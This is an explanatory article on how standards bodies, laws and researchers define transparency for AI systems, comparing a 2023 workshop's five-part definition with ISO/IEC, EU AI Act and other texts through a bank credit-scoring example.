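# Defining transparency for AI systems as meaningful, faithful, comprehensive, accessible and understandable information

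## The five-part definition and the terms it relies on

Transparency concerns what people can find out about an AI system, such as what it is for, how it works, how often it goes wrong and how it affects people. Laws, technical standards and company policies require it in different words, and Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, call it "widely required but poorly defined". In January 2023, participants in a standards workshop in London proposed defining it as the "availability in relation to stakeholders of meaningful, faithful, comprehensive, accessible and understandable information" on the relevant aspects of an AI system. A stakeholder is anyone who can affect a decision or activity, can be affected by it, or believes that it affects them.

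Suppose a woman applies to her bank for a loan. The bank enters her details into a credit-scoring system bought from a software company, the score comes out low, and the bank sends her a letter refusing the loan. To be meaningful, the letter has to address something she needs to know, such as why the bank refused or what she could change. To be faithful, it has to match what the system did with her application and how. To be comprehensive, it has to cover everything that matters for her purpose, including whatever the bank would rather leave out. It is accessible if she can get it without special effort, and understandable if she can follow it. These readings follow ordinary usage, because the workshop's participants left the five adjectives, or qualifiers, undefined.

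### The workshop and its text

The AI Standards Hub, a British programme that encourages people to take part in writing AI standards, held the workshop at the Alan Turing Institute on 11 January 2023. According to the Hub's *Event review*, 21 people from companies, government and regulators, civil society and academia came to comment on early drafts of two joint AI standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC 12792 was to be a taxonomy of the information that an organisation can disclose about an AI system, and ISO/IEC TS 6254 covered ways of explaining how AI systems behave. Adam Leon Smith and Lauriane Aufrant, who were both helping to develop these standards inside ISO/IEC, led the session, and most of the session was about definitions.

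The event lasted five hours. Its page, AI Standards Hub's *Towards transparent and explainable AI*, lists preparatory reading and no requirement for earlier experience of standards work. The proposal is what a small mixed group could agree on in an afternoon, and its authority rests only on the quality of its wording.

The AI Standards Hub's *Output from workshop on ISO/IEC standards for AI transparency and explainability*, a thread on the Hub's public forum, contains the full text and people's comments on it. Under the definition, a note lists "relevant aspects" of a system, which may include its life cycle, functionality, operation and impact on "AI subjects", ISO/IEC's name for those a system affects. In the loan case, life cycle would cover which past loans the software company used to build the model and when anyone last checked it. Functionality would be that the model estimates the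 chance of default. Operation would cover how the bank uses the score, for instance whether a loan officer may overrule it, and impact would cover how often the bank refuses people who would have repaid. Because the wording is "may include", the note sets no minimum, and somebody still has to decide which aspects are relevant to whom.

The participants also considered "truthful" instead of "faithful" but judged "faithful" more appropriate, without recording a reason. In the comments, one person preferred "trustworthy" to either word. Another, who had been at the workshop, asked the Hub to write down what each word was meant to convey. This commenter thought "truthful" demands more, since it obliges the writer to reveal the facts, while a faithful account only has to represent them honestly, and suggested that the definition could perhaps use both. Smith answered that he had changed the text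 to "truthful for now". The definition at the top of the thread still reads "faithful", so it is unclear which word went to ISO/IEC.

The choice between "faithful" and "truthful" matters in practice. Suppose the bank's letter reads, "We cannot offer you a loan. Your debts are high for your income." Her debts are high for her income, but the model lowered her score for another reason, such as two changes of address in a year. The letter misleads her about the decision even though each statement in it is true. "Faithful" rules out this letter because it requires the information to reflect how the system works, while "truthful" rules it out only on the commenter's strong reading.

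Participants in the thread also observed that some definitions treat transparency as disclosure, and that because the disclosed information is "full", it may not be meaningful, accessible or understandable. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey on the data behind large language models (the models that generate text in chatbots), contains such a definition. It requires the developer to disclose the model's parameters, which are the numbers it learned in training, and requires that users can observe everything around the model, such as the filters on its input and output and the raw scores behind each word. A bank that met this standard would send the applicant the whole model as a file of numbers. She would learn nothing from it, though an auditor with the right tools might learn a good deal. The five-part definition rules out such a letter because it requires information that the stakeholder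 can understand. However, it also requires the information to be "comprehensive", which favours fuller disclosure.

"Accessible" is also ambiguous, though less so. In a note beside a separate definition of explainability, the participants said they meant the word in its general sense, not in reference to disability. The definition of transparency has no such note, so it is unclear whether a letter that a blind applicant cannot read counts as accessible. A commenter suggested "on-hand and available" as a clearer phrase.

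### The wording that ISO and IEC published

The Hub took comments until 1 February 2023 and planned to send a final version to the ISO/IEC working group. Both standards came out in 2025. Neither wording of transparency contains any of the five qualifiers.

Under ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), a system is transparent if "appropriate information about the system is communicated to relevant stakeholders". ISO/IEC took this definition from their 2022 vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, and changed only "made available" to "communicated", as they record beneath the entry. Two months later, the introduction to ISO/IEC 12792 (2025) used different wording, in which stakeholders "receive relevant information about the system", but the body of that standard returns to "made available". CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, adopted ISO/IEC 12792 unchanged as *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025),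 and their members in 34 countries had until May 2026 to make it a national standard.

| Text | Kind of information | What has to happen to it | For whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 22989, 2022 | appropriate | "made available" | relevant stakeholders |
| Workshop proposal, January 2023 | meaningful, faithful, comprehensive, accessible and understandable, on relevant aspects | "availability" | stakeholders |
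| ISO/IEC TS 6254, September 2025 | appropriate | "communicated" | relevant stakeholders |
| ISO/IEC 12792, November 2025, introduction | relevant | "receive" | stakeholders |
| ISO/IEC 12792, November 2025, clause 5.4 | appropriate | "made available" | relevant stakeholders |

"Appropriate" could cover all five qualifiers, and its flexibility suits a standard meant for any kind of organisation. But the bank cannot tell from the word which faults to look for in its letter, and the applicant has little to point to if the letter has one. An organisation can also use the word to justify withholding information. According to a note in ISO/IEC TS 6254, inappropriate disclosure of some aspects of a system can breach security, privacy or confidentiality. The five-part definition has no equivalent note, which is a real gap because, read literally, the definition gives an organisation no ground for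 keeping any relevant aspect secret.

The workshop's text arguably uses the weaker verb. A report on a website is available even if the applicant never hears of it. To communicate it, the bank would have to tell her, and for her to receive it, it would have to reach her. "Accessible" makes up some of the difference, depending on how much effort one thinks an applicant should have to make.

The word "relevant" also moved. It limits the stakeholders in the 2022 wording and the aspects of the system in the workshop's. If a residents' group suspects that the bank refuses too many people in its district, the bank can reply under the 2022 wording that the group is not a relevant stakeholder. Under the workshop's wording, anyone who believes they are affected is a stakeholder, so the bank can only dispute which aspects of the system are relevant.

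Neither standard's introduction explains why the standard omits the qualifiers. The year after the workshop, Serwano, a consulting manager at the British standards body BSI, presented the draft for public comment in a post for the Hub, *BS EN ISO/IEC 12792*. Serwano recalled the workshop but did not mention its definition.

### Systems, models and the people around them

ISO/IEC (2022) defines an AI system as an engineered system that "generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people have set. A model is a mathematical or other logical representation of something. In the loan case, the model is the formula that turns facts about an applicant into a score. The software company produced it by machine learning, letting a program adjust the numbers in the formula until the results fitted its records of past loans. The formula's measurable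 inputs are its features, which may differ from what the applicant typed into the form. For example, she enters her salary and her debts, but the model may receive only the ratio between them.

The system is the model together with what surrounds it, here the software that computes the ratio, the cut-off score, and the screen that the loan officer reads. An account can therefore describe the model faithfully but explain the decision poorly. Suppose the applicant scored 580, and the bank had raised its cut-off from 550 to 600 the week before. She would have got the loan under the old cut-off, but nothing inside the model would show that. Brännström and colleagues, who studied a recruitment tool that a municipality was about to introduce, similarly point out that "Why was the candidate rejected?" is a question about a whole process, of which the algorithm is one part. They use the term "framing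 trap", from earlier work by Selbst and others, for the mistake of judging the process by the properties of a component, such as the model's accuracy.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its own work. The applicant is an affected person, someone about whom an AI system helps to make a decision. ISO/IEC's vocabulary is finer, with providers, producers, customers, partners and subjects, and it can confuse a newcomer. ISO/IEC TS 6254 calls a person applying for a loan an "end user", while its examples of "AI users" include a judge who consults a risk score and a doctor with a diagnostic tool, who have the same role as the loan officer. The term "affected person" distinguishes the applicant from people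 in that role.

A disclosure is any information about an AI system given to a stakeholder. The provider's manual for the bank and the bank's letter are both disclosures. The provider knows what data went into the model, the bank knows its own cut-off, and the applicant, who may need both facts, deals only with the bank. Brännström and colleagues add that the roles of provider and deployer are rarely clearly separated. Organisations adapt a system after delivery or act as both provider and deployer, and documentation that one side wrote from its own perspective reaches readers on the other.

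### Transparency, explainability and interpretability

ISO/IEC TS 6254 defines explainability as the quality of an AI system that lets a particular audience understand why the system behaves as it does. ISO/IEC explicitly state that this does not include transparency, and each can occur without the other. A provider that publishes its data sources and error rates is being transparent, but this information doesn't explain why the system refused a particular loan applicant. If the bank's loan officer can see which features lowered her score but the bank doesn't tell her, the system is explainable to the officer but not transparent to the applicant.

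A local explanation describes how the model arrived at one output, and a global explanation describes how it works in general. The applicant mostly wants a local explanation, while a regulator may want a global one. Both kinds are often post hoc, meaning someone builds them by analysing the model after training.

ISO/IEC's definition of "explanation" is more permissive than the five-part definition. An explanation can express a rationale, which names causes that affected the decision, or a justification, which gives sufficient grounds for the decision whether or not they affected it. The letter about the applicant's debts is a justification. TS 6254 also allows an explanation for an end user to "optimize for comprehension (and control) over faithfulness" to the system's inner workings. There is a case for this, since an applicant can pay off debts but cannot undo a change of address. But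 a bank that sent such a letter would not meet the five-part definition's requirement that information be faithful.

Brännström and colleagues place explainability methods on the supply side of transparency and the questions a stakeholder legitimately needs answered on the demand side. In their account, a system is transparent to that stakeholder to the degree that its structure can settle those questions. If the bank kept no record of the cut-off that applied on the day, no explanation method can recover it. They deliberately set aside whether the recipient can understand the answer, so their account covers less than the five-part definition, which makes understanding part of transparency. But they identify a condition that has to hold before anyone starts writing the letter.

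"Interpretability" is the least settled of these terms. The text posted by the AI Standards Hub defines it as how easily a stakeholder can comprehend a system's objective and the reasons for its behaviour. It defines explainability, in the technical sense, as the system's capability to produce those reasons correctly. One commenter wanted a stricter test, in which a model is interpretable if an expert can fairly easily predict its output from its input. Smith doubted that this would hold in all cases. ISO/IEC later used the name "simulatability" for a closely related idea, that people can work through the criteria in their heads and obtain the output.

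Researchers also disagree about whether interpretability and explainability are different things. *Tracing the Data Trail* treats interpretability as a quality built into a model by design, which lets people reason about its behaviour without auxiliary tools, and reports that separating it from explainability is increasingly common. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), an interview study on explaining language software, 10 of 15 interviews supported a similar view, that interpretability means understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, regardless of the particular output. The study's literature review found that some works treat the two words as synonyms, while others distinguish them but disagree on the difference.

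ISO/IEC added "interpretability" to the title of TS 6254 between the 2023 draft and publication, but the text uses "explainability" for both concepts. Using "explainability" for both is also safer when writing disclosures. If a provider advertises its credit model as "interpretable", the bank should ask whether a person can read the model directly or a separate tool explains it afterwards.

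## How the main governance texts define transparency

The texts that define transparency address different readers and differ in legal force, so a software company writing a manual for a bank, and the bank writing a letter to a loan applicant, must each first know whose definition its disclosure has to meet. The European Union's AI Act and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data, bind companies directly. California's SB 53 binds the developers of the most powerful AI models. The Council of Europe's convention on AI binds the states that join it. Companies can choose whether to follow the other texts, which are the AI principles of the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich democracies), the 2019 guidelines of an EU expert group, the American AI Risk Management Framework and the engineering standard IEEE 7001.

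*Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, compares seven governance texts, including the AI Act, the expert group's guidelines and ISO/IEC's vocabulary. At least two of the paper's seven authors read each text and judged which notions of transparency it distinctly contained. Almost all the texts required transparency and tied it to explainability. They differed considerably on what information to provide and to whom, and their definitions were often vague.

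The texts also differ in how much of an AI system's life cycle they cover. The OECD's account ends with operation and monitoring, while ISO/IEC's includes retirement. If the software company withdraws its credit model, a text that includes retirement can require the company to document that it deleted the applicants' data, but a text that ends with monitoring has no stage where that requirement would fit.

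### What each text requires

The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, revised in 2024, asks for "meaningful information, appropriate to the context, and consistent with the state of art". The information should give people a general understanding of AI systems, make them aware when they are dealing with one, and enable those affected to understand and challenge an output. Organisations should provide plain information on the data sources, factors, processes "and/or" logic that led to the output, but only "where feasible and useful". A bank could therefore name its data sources, leave out the factors, and argue that it had complied.

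The OECD's rationale for the principle acknowledges that the term has "multiple meanings". It also says that transparency does not generally extend to source code or proprietary datasets, which may be trade secrets or too technical to be useful. According to the OECD, requiring explainability may reduce accuracy, because a model that people can understand may have to use fewer variables. It may also harm privacy or security and burden small companies.

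The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI divided transparency into three parts in its 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Traceability means keeping records of the data and processes behind an output. Explainability concerns the reasons for the output, and communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what it can and cannot do. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) describes the guidelines as saying that an explanation should suit the expertise of its recipient, who might be a layperson, regulator or researcher. Recital 27 of the AI Act condenses the three parts into one sentence and adds that affected people should be told about their rights. Recitals state a law's aims but do not themselves create duties.

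Article 12(1) of the GDPR requires an organisation to present information about its use of someone's data in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, in clear and plain language. "Transparent" is itself one of the adjectives, so the article does little to define it. Other articles specify what the information must include, such as "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Nannini and colleagues report that critics found these provisions too vague to apply. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice made them more definite in a case about an Austrian credit-scoring company. It held that the person scored can require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, which is close to requiring that the explanation be faithful.

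The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. The framework reserves "meaningful transparency" for cases where that information also suits the recipient's role or knowledge.

IEEE 7001 (2021), a standard from an international association of engineers, is closer to the five-part definition. It defines transparency as giving a stakeholder honest information relevant to the causes of an action or decision, in a form meaningful to that stakeholder. It also sets levels of transparency for different groups.

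The explanatory report to the Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) describes transparency as openness and clarity in the governance of AI. Under this definition, a system's decision processes and general operation should be accessible and understandable to the people working with it, and to other stakeholders only where necessary and appropriate. A state could therefore decide that they need not be accessible or understandable to a loan applicant, for example.

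In SB 53 (2025), transparency means publication. The law covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and does not cover the credit model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and all covered developers must publish a report with each new model. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

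| Text | Main readers | Qualifiers it covers | Qualifiers it lacks | What a discloser could leave out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD, principle 1.3 | stakeholders and affected people | meaningful, understandable; faithful by implication | comprehensive, accessible | the factors, if it names the data sources |
| EU expert group, 2019 | users, affected people, auditors | understandable; faithful in part, through traceability | meaningful, comprehensive, accessible | unfavourable facts that nobody asks about |
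| AI Act, recital 27 | deployers and affected persons | none expressly | all five | the reasons for a decision, if it states the person's rights |
| AI Act, Article 13(2) | deployers | near equivalents of all five | none | anything addressed to affected persons |
| GDPR, Article 12(1) | people whose data an organisation uses | accessible, understandable | meaningful, faithful, comprehensive | whatever other articles do not require |
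| IEEE 7001 | each stakeholder group | meaningful, faithful, understandable | comprehensive, accessible | facts unrelated to the causes of a decision, such as the makeup of the test data |
| NIST framework | people who interact with the system | meaningful and understandable, in its fuller sense | faithful, comprehensive, accessible | poor test results |
| Council of Europe report | people working with AI; others where appropriate | accessible, understandable | meaningful, faithful, comprehensive | the error rate |
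| SB 53 | the public and the state | accessible; faithful in part, through the ban on misleading statements | meaningful, comprehensive, understandable | a version that laypeople can follow |

The terms match only loosely, and another reader might fill some cells differently. But most of the texts include "understandable" or a similar word, while only Article 13(2) of the AI Act has a general equivalent of "comprehensive". A short, clear letter would therefore satisfy most of these definitions even if it omitted the most damaging fact.

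### Article 13(2) beside the five qualifiers

Article 13 applies to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes systems for scoring people's creditworthiness. The provider must supply instructions for use. In the loan case, these are the software company's manual for the bank. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, contains the current wording. The instructions must contain "concise, complete, correct and clear" information that is "relevant, accessible and comprehensible" to deployers.

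| Five-part definition | Article 13(2) | How they differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| meaningful | relevant | A fact can be relevant to the bank's use even if the bank can do nothing with it |
| faithful | correct | "Correct" applies to statements, "faithful" to the account as a whole |
| comprehensive | complete | Article 13(3) sets a minimum list for "complete" |
| accessible | accessible | The word is the same |
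| understandable | comprehensible | Article 13(2) names the reader, the deployer |
| no equivalent | concise | It limits length |
| no equivalent | clear | It concerns the writing, whoever reads it |

"Comprehensive" and "comprehensible" are easy to confuse when comparing the two lists. "Comprehensive" refers to how much the information covers, and "comprehensible" to whether a reader can follow it.

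The difference between "faithful" and "correct" is the most important in practice. Suppose the manual reads, "The ratio of debt to income has the largest effect on the score." That is correct on average over all applicants, but for people who have moved house recently, the change of address has a larger effect. A loan officer who relies on the manual will misread their scores, because the manual is unfaithful to how the model treats them. A provider who checks the manual sentence by sentence would miss this fault, but someone who reads "complete" strictly would catch it, since the manual omits something the bank needs.

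"Complete" has a more definite meaning than "comprehensive" because Article 13(3) lists what the instructions must contain at least. The list includes the system's intended purpose, its tested level of accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could lower that accuracy or create risks, and human oversight measures. It also covers maintenance and any changes to the system the provider planned in advance. Several items apply only "where applicable" or "when appropriate", including the system's performance for particular groups of people and its ability to provide information that explains its output. If the credit model has no such ability, the software company has nothing to report under that item. Article 13(1) still separately requires the system to be transparent enough for the bank, as deployer, to interpret its output and use it appropriately.

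The word "concise" improves on the five-part definition, which sets no limit on length. A 900-page manual could be comprehensive and understandable, yet no loan officer would find the warning about recent movers in it. However, a provider could also use "concise" as an excuse to leave the warning out. The Act reduces this tension by requiring different documents for different readers. Under Article 11, the full technical documentation must give authorities the information they need to check compliance "in a clear and comprehensive form". The bank receives a shorter document, which must contain at least the information listed in Article 13(3).

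The Act also helps clarify "accessible", which the workshop's participants left ambiguous in their definition of transparency. Article 13(2) probably uses the word in its general sense, that the deployer can obtain the information, because Article 16 separately requires high-risk systems to meet the EU's accessibility directives, which protect people with disabilities.

All seven adjectives describe information owed to the bank. The applicant's entitlement is in Article 86, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces. The article entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. It doesn't use the words "correct" or "complete", although an explanation that gave the wrong main elements would hardly comply.

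### User-appropriate, user-centered and honest

In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) propose an alternative set of three qualifiers. They argue that ideal transparency lets people decide for themselves whether to trust a system and its decisions, and that information should therefore be user-appropriate, user-centered and honest. User-appropriate information is understandable in content, style and level of detail. User-centered information gives insight into the behaviour users observe in their own dealings with the system. They define honest information as "true, as comprehensive as necessary, and without intent to deceive" by those who build or own the system.

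"User-appropriate" corresponds to "understandable", and "user-centered" to part of "meaningful". "Honest" combines "faithful" and "comprehensive", but its phrase "as comprehensive as necessary" sets a limit that the five-part definition lacks. No term in the set corresponds to "accessible", so a user-appropriate and honest report would count as transparent even if users could not obtain it.

Whether the bank intended to deceive the applicant is a useful test for its letter about her debts. If the bank knew that her changes of address had lowered the score and wrote about her debts to avoid an argument, the letter is dishonest, even if every sentence in it is true. But intent is hard to prove, and there is none in the more ordinary case where the bank's explanation software picked out the wrong feature and the bank believed it. The statement about her debts would still be true in that case.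 The term "faithful" covers both cases because it refers to whether the letter matches the model.

The word "user" also fits the applicant poorly, because the loan officer uses the scoring system and the applicant may never see it. Mei and colleagues refer to "users and stakeholders" in stating their ideal, but their definition of "user-centered" depends on a person's own interactions with a system. That definition works well for a chatbot, but "in relation to stakeholders" is the better phrase for credit, hiring or benefits, where the people most affected often have no interaction to observe.

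### Whether transparency belongs to the system or to its audience

Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, find that researchers in explainable AI, the field that develops explainability methods, discuss transparency as a formal property of a program in isolation. In law, according to the paper, transparency is a quality of the dealings between an AI system and its users, developers, owners and the wider society. The authors call this mismatch the "transparency gap".

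The engineers' usage is practical because, if transparency is a property of the model, a tester can examine the model once and the result holds for every reader. A skilled person can trace a formula that adds up five weighted features, whoever the bank is writing to. A provider can build a system to meet such a requirement without having to foresee everyone who will ask about a decision, which it could not do.

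But Gyevnar and colleagues point out that the weights of even this simple kind of model will probably mean nothing to a layperson. Disclosing the formula would then make the model transparent to an auditor but not to the applicant. Mei and colleagues add that too much disclosure can overload people and lower their trust, so disclosing everything to everyone would not solve the problem.

Article 13(1) combines the two views. It treats transparency as a property of the system by requiring providers to design for it, and it sets the threshold by what deployers can do with the output. This seems right because whether a disclosure succeeds depends on its reader, so a definition needs to specify an audience, as the five-part definition does. The system's design still matters because even a well-written disclosure can't supply facts that the system never recorded.

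### Information made available and information understood

The NIST framework and ISO/IEC's 2022 wording require that information be available. The OECD principle goes further and aims to enable people to understand an output. Making information available is much easier to do and to check than making sure people understand it. A bank can prove that it sent an applicant a letter, but it can't control how carefully the applicant reads it. Available information also serves people other than the addressee. A journalist or consumer group may use a table of refusal rates that most applicants would skip.

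Privacy notices illustrate the weakness of this approach. According to Mei and colleagues, companies in places with little regulation commonly write them in legal jargon and let people agree or decline. Some people accept because they have no alternative, and others come away falsely believing they control their data. Making the information available has therefore left some readers worse informed about their own position than before.

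Lawmakers are nonetheless reluctant to hold organisations responsible for what individuals understand. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) rewrote the AI Act's rule on training staff who work with AI. Organisations must now support their staff's knowledge of AI, but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The same caution would apply more strongly to applicants, because the bank cannot train them.

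"Understandable" and "comprehensible" fall between these positions. They require that the intended readers could follow the information. The bank can test this by trying its letter on a few people like the applicant before sending it to thousands. Under this standard, the bank is responsible for the quality of the letter but not for whether each person pays attention to it.

### An end in itself or a means to other things

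The transparency gap also concerns what transparency is for. Gyevnar and colleagues argue that explainable AI treats transparency as an end, needed simply because AI systems are complex. The AI Act, still a draft when they wrote, treats it as a means to accountability, human rights and other values. They distinguish trustworthy systems, which give users good reasons to accept an output as correct, from accountable ones, which let people allocate blame if the output turns out to be wrong. Information chosen for one purpose can be useless for the other. The loan officer needs the model's error rate to judge whether to accept an output, while the applicant's lawyer, who wants to allocate blame, needs to know who chose the cut-off and when.

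In *The Ethics of Information Transparency* (2009), the philosophers Matteo Turilli and Luciano Floridi make the general argument that transparency is a "pro-ethical" condition, which can enable or impair ethical principles, rather than an ethical principle in itself. On this view, the moral value of disclosure depends on its effects. Publishing the model's features and weights might help the residents' group show that the bank treats their district unfairly, but it might also help a fraudster write an application that scores well.

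Gyevnar and colleagues discuss several legal scholars on this point. Emre Bayamlıoğlu argues that the right to contest a decision should determine what an organisation discloses, and that a disclosure should be judged by how much it helps people contest decisions. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warn that if the law requires only that a person receive some explanation, it may permit poor automated decisions as long as each comes with an explanation, even one that nobody can use.

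If disclosure is only a means, however, the bank can refuse to explain a correct decision by arguing that the applicant has nothing to contest. Many people would think it still owes her the reason. The bank is also poorly equipped to judge how useful a disclosure would be, since it does not know what she or the residents' group might do with it. It is therefore safer to use the purpose of a disclosure to decide what to include than to decide whether to make one. The five-part definition states no purpose, so a writer who applies it has to supply one before testing whether a disclosure is "meaningful" or "comprehensive".

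### One definition for law and engineering

Mei and colleagues tabulate seven definitions of transparency from different fields. Researchers concerned with reproducibility define it as disclosing what someone needs to reproduce a system's performance, while those concerned with fairness define it as disclosing how a system represents and treats different groups. Mei and colleagues complain that policymakers make vague demands and engineers then solve some other problem. Genovesi and colleagues likewise conclude that transparency needs clarification and standardisation before anyone can apply it consistently.

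Nannini and colleagues reviewed policies on explainability in the EU, the US and the UK, and found that these policies often rest on "coarse notions" of what an explanation is. They warn that vague terms give organisations a great deal of discretion in how they explain their systems, and that some will use it to look ethical with little effort. Adam Leon Smith, one of the three authors, co-led the London workshop in the same year. The five-part definition can be read as an attempt to leave organisations less discretion.

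Gyevnar and colleagues doubt that a shared definition would settle the matter. They compare transparency with causation. Scientists use "cause" to explain what they observe, but a court asks which causes make somebody responsible, so not every scientific cause is a legal one. They argue that the law has to adapt technical concepts to its own purposes and will do so with transparency. Engineers should therefore ask which design decisions help or hinder the Act's aims, rather than read its transparency requirements as engineering instructions.

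They want clearer terms, but they also identify problems that clearer terms would not solve. An explainability method can itself meet the Act's definition of an AI system, so it is unclear whether the law treats the model and the tool that explains it as one system or two. Different methods can also give very different explanations from the same data, so a certifier needs some way to decide which to accept.

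EU law uses broad adjectives, such as "correct" and "complete", and standards organisations write the detailed requirements under them. A provider that follows a standard the EU has formally recognised for this purpose is presumed to have met the corresponding part of the law. This lets judges and engineers work from different texts, but the adjectives have little agreed technical meaning until the standard exists.

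### What applies now

In July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The European Union attributes the postponement to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities.

| Provision of the AI Act | Applies from |
| --- | --- |
| Article 50, transparency duties for certain systems such as chatbots | 2 August 2026 |
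| Article 50(2), marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Article 86, right to an explanation | 2 August 2026, with doubts about its effect |
| Article 13, for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13, for products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

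The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date, because the amended Article 113 postpones only parts of Chapter III. The European Commission's *Article 86*, a page of its online edition of the Act, places the right in Chapter IX. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* also notes that the postponement is limited to Chapter III.

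Even so, the right may have almost nothing to apply to before December 2027. It covers decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed chapter. Article 111(2) also exempts operators, including deployers such as the bank, for high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules apply, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. The counterargument is that Annex III already lists the systems in question, and that a right that applies from August 2026 must have been meant to have some effect. The wording seems to favour the first reading, but a bank that receives a request today would be unwise to rely on it. The applicant may in any case have rights under the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. The EU has proposed changes to the GDPR too, and White & Case reported in the summer of 2026 that they were still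 under negotiation.

Under Article 111(2), if the software company sells its credit model to a first customer before 2 December 2027 and leaves the design unchanged, it can keep selling the model without ever writing instructions that meet Article 13(2). Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank that wants those instructions for an older system will have to ask for them in its contract.

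The European standard meant to add detail, prEN 18229-2, is still a draft. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed it as under development in July. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards institute's project page, gives January 2027 for the draft's publication in Germany. The standard is easier to find by number, because that page titles it "Accuracy and robustness" although the abstract describes a standard on transparency. The parts of the series seem to have changed places, since ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a Serbian listing, still had transparency in Part 3 with human oversight in March 2026.

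Part 1, on logging, is further along. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that it went out in May 2026 for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. If Part 2 goes out for enquiry in early 2027, the committee will have less than a year to deal with comments and publish it before Article 13 applies to credit scoring. According to DIN, the standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. So it should help the software company with its manual more than the bank with its letter.

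## Meaningful: deciding who needs which information

Information is meaningful to someone if it answers a question they have reason to ask and lets them act on the answer. The same fact can be meaningful to one reader and of little use to another. The credit model's error rate over the past year may help a regulator decide whether to investigate the bank, but a refused applicant can do little with it. If the bank tells her that two changes of address lowered her score, she can wait a year and apply again, or argue that moving house doesn't make her a bad debtor.

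"Act" should be read broadly. In *Think About the Stakeholders First!*, Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich (2022) give the example of a loan refused because of the applicant's age, and point out that the applicant can do nothing effective about that reason. But an applicant who learns that her age counted against her can complain of discrimination, and one who learns that nothing would have changed the result can stop applying to that lender and try another.

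### Writing down the questions

To decide what information is meaningful, whoever prepares a disclosure can first list the stakeholders, then write down each one's questions and the action each answer would serve, and finally mark which questions the system can answer. Bell and colleagues propose a similar order for engineers, who would start with the stakeholder, then identify the stakeholder's goal and specific question, and choose an explainability method last. Researchers have more often invented a method first and then looked for people who might need it.

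Bell and colleagues also describe a system that Portugal's national employment agency used to rate unemployed people as at low, medium or high risk of staying out of work for a year or more. Job counsellors used the ratings to assign help such as retraining. The developers produced explanations for engineers, policymakers and counsellors, but did not consider the unemployed people themselves. Someone with a low-risk rating who expected a long search had no explanation to use in arguing for more help. The explanations made the counsellors more confident but made their decisions slightly worse.

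Writing down what a person wants to do with an answer makes it possible to check whether the answer is enough for that purpose. ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the British data protection regulator, lists the purposes of each type of explanation. The reasons for a decision help a person challenge it or change their behaviour. Information about the input data lets them spot errors, and contact details for the responsible team tell them where to ask for a human review. If a bank's refusal letter gave good reasons but no contact details, the applicant would not know how to object.

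For the bank loan, the list might begin like this:

| Stakeholder | Question | Action the answer serves | Can the system answer it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant | Why did the bank refuse me? | Contest the refusal or accept it | Yes, if the bank stored her score, her features and that day's cut-off |
| Applicant | What would have got me the loan? | Pay off debts, wait, or try another lender | Yes, if the bank can rerun the model with other inputs |
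| Loan officer | How far can I trust the score for this applicant? | Follow the score or overrule it | Partly: the manual gives the accuracy for all applicants, but not for recent movers |
| Regulator | Does the bank refuse more people in some districts? | Open an investigation | Yes, from the bank's records of applications |
| Regulator | How many of the people refused would have repaid? | Order a change to the model or the cut-off | No: the bank never lent to them |
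| Provider | Does the model still predict defaults among this bank's customers? | Retrain the model or withdraw it | No, unless the bank sends back its repayment records |

The list includes the provider as a reader, even though it built the model, because only the bank knows what happened to the loans. No explainability method can reveal how many refused applicants would have repaid. The bank could estimate that number, or lend to a few people below the cut-off and see whether they repay. The last column is therefore worth filling in before the system goes into use, while the bank can still decide what to record.

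### Which questions a system can answer

Brännström and colleagues published a model in October 2026 that makes this last step more exact. They define a role's "legitimate questions" as what someone in that role needs to know to exercise their rights or meet their duties. They represent the whole decision process, including the human steps, as a network of places that hold information and channels that transform it. They treat a question as the set of its possible answers. The system settles the question if exactly one of those answers fits the network, and partly settles it if the network rules some of them out.

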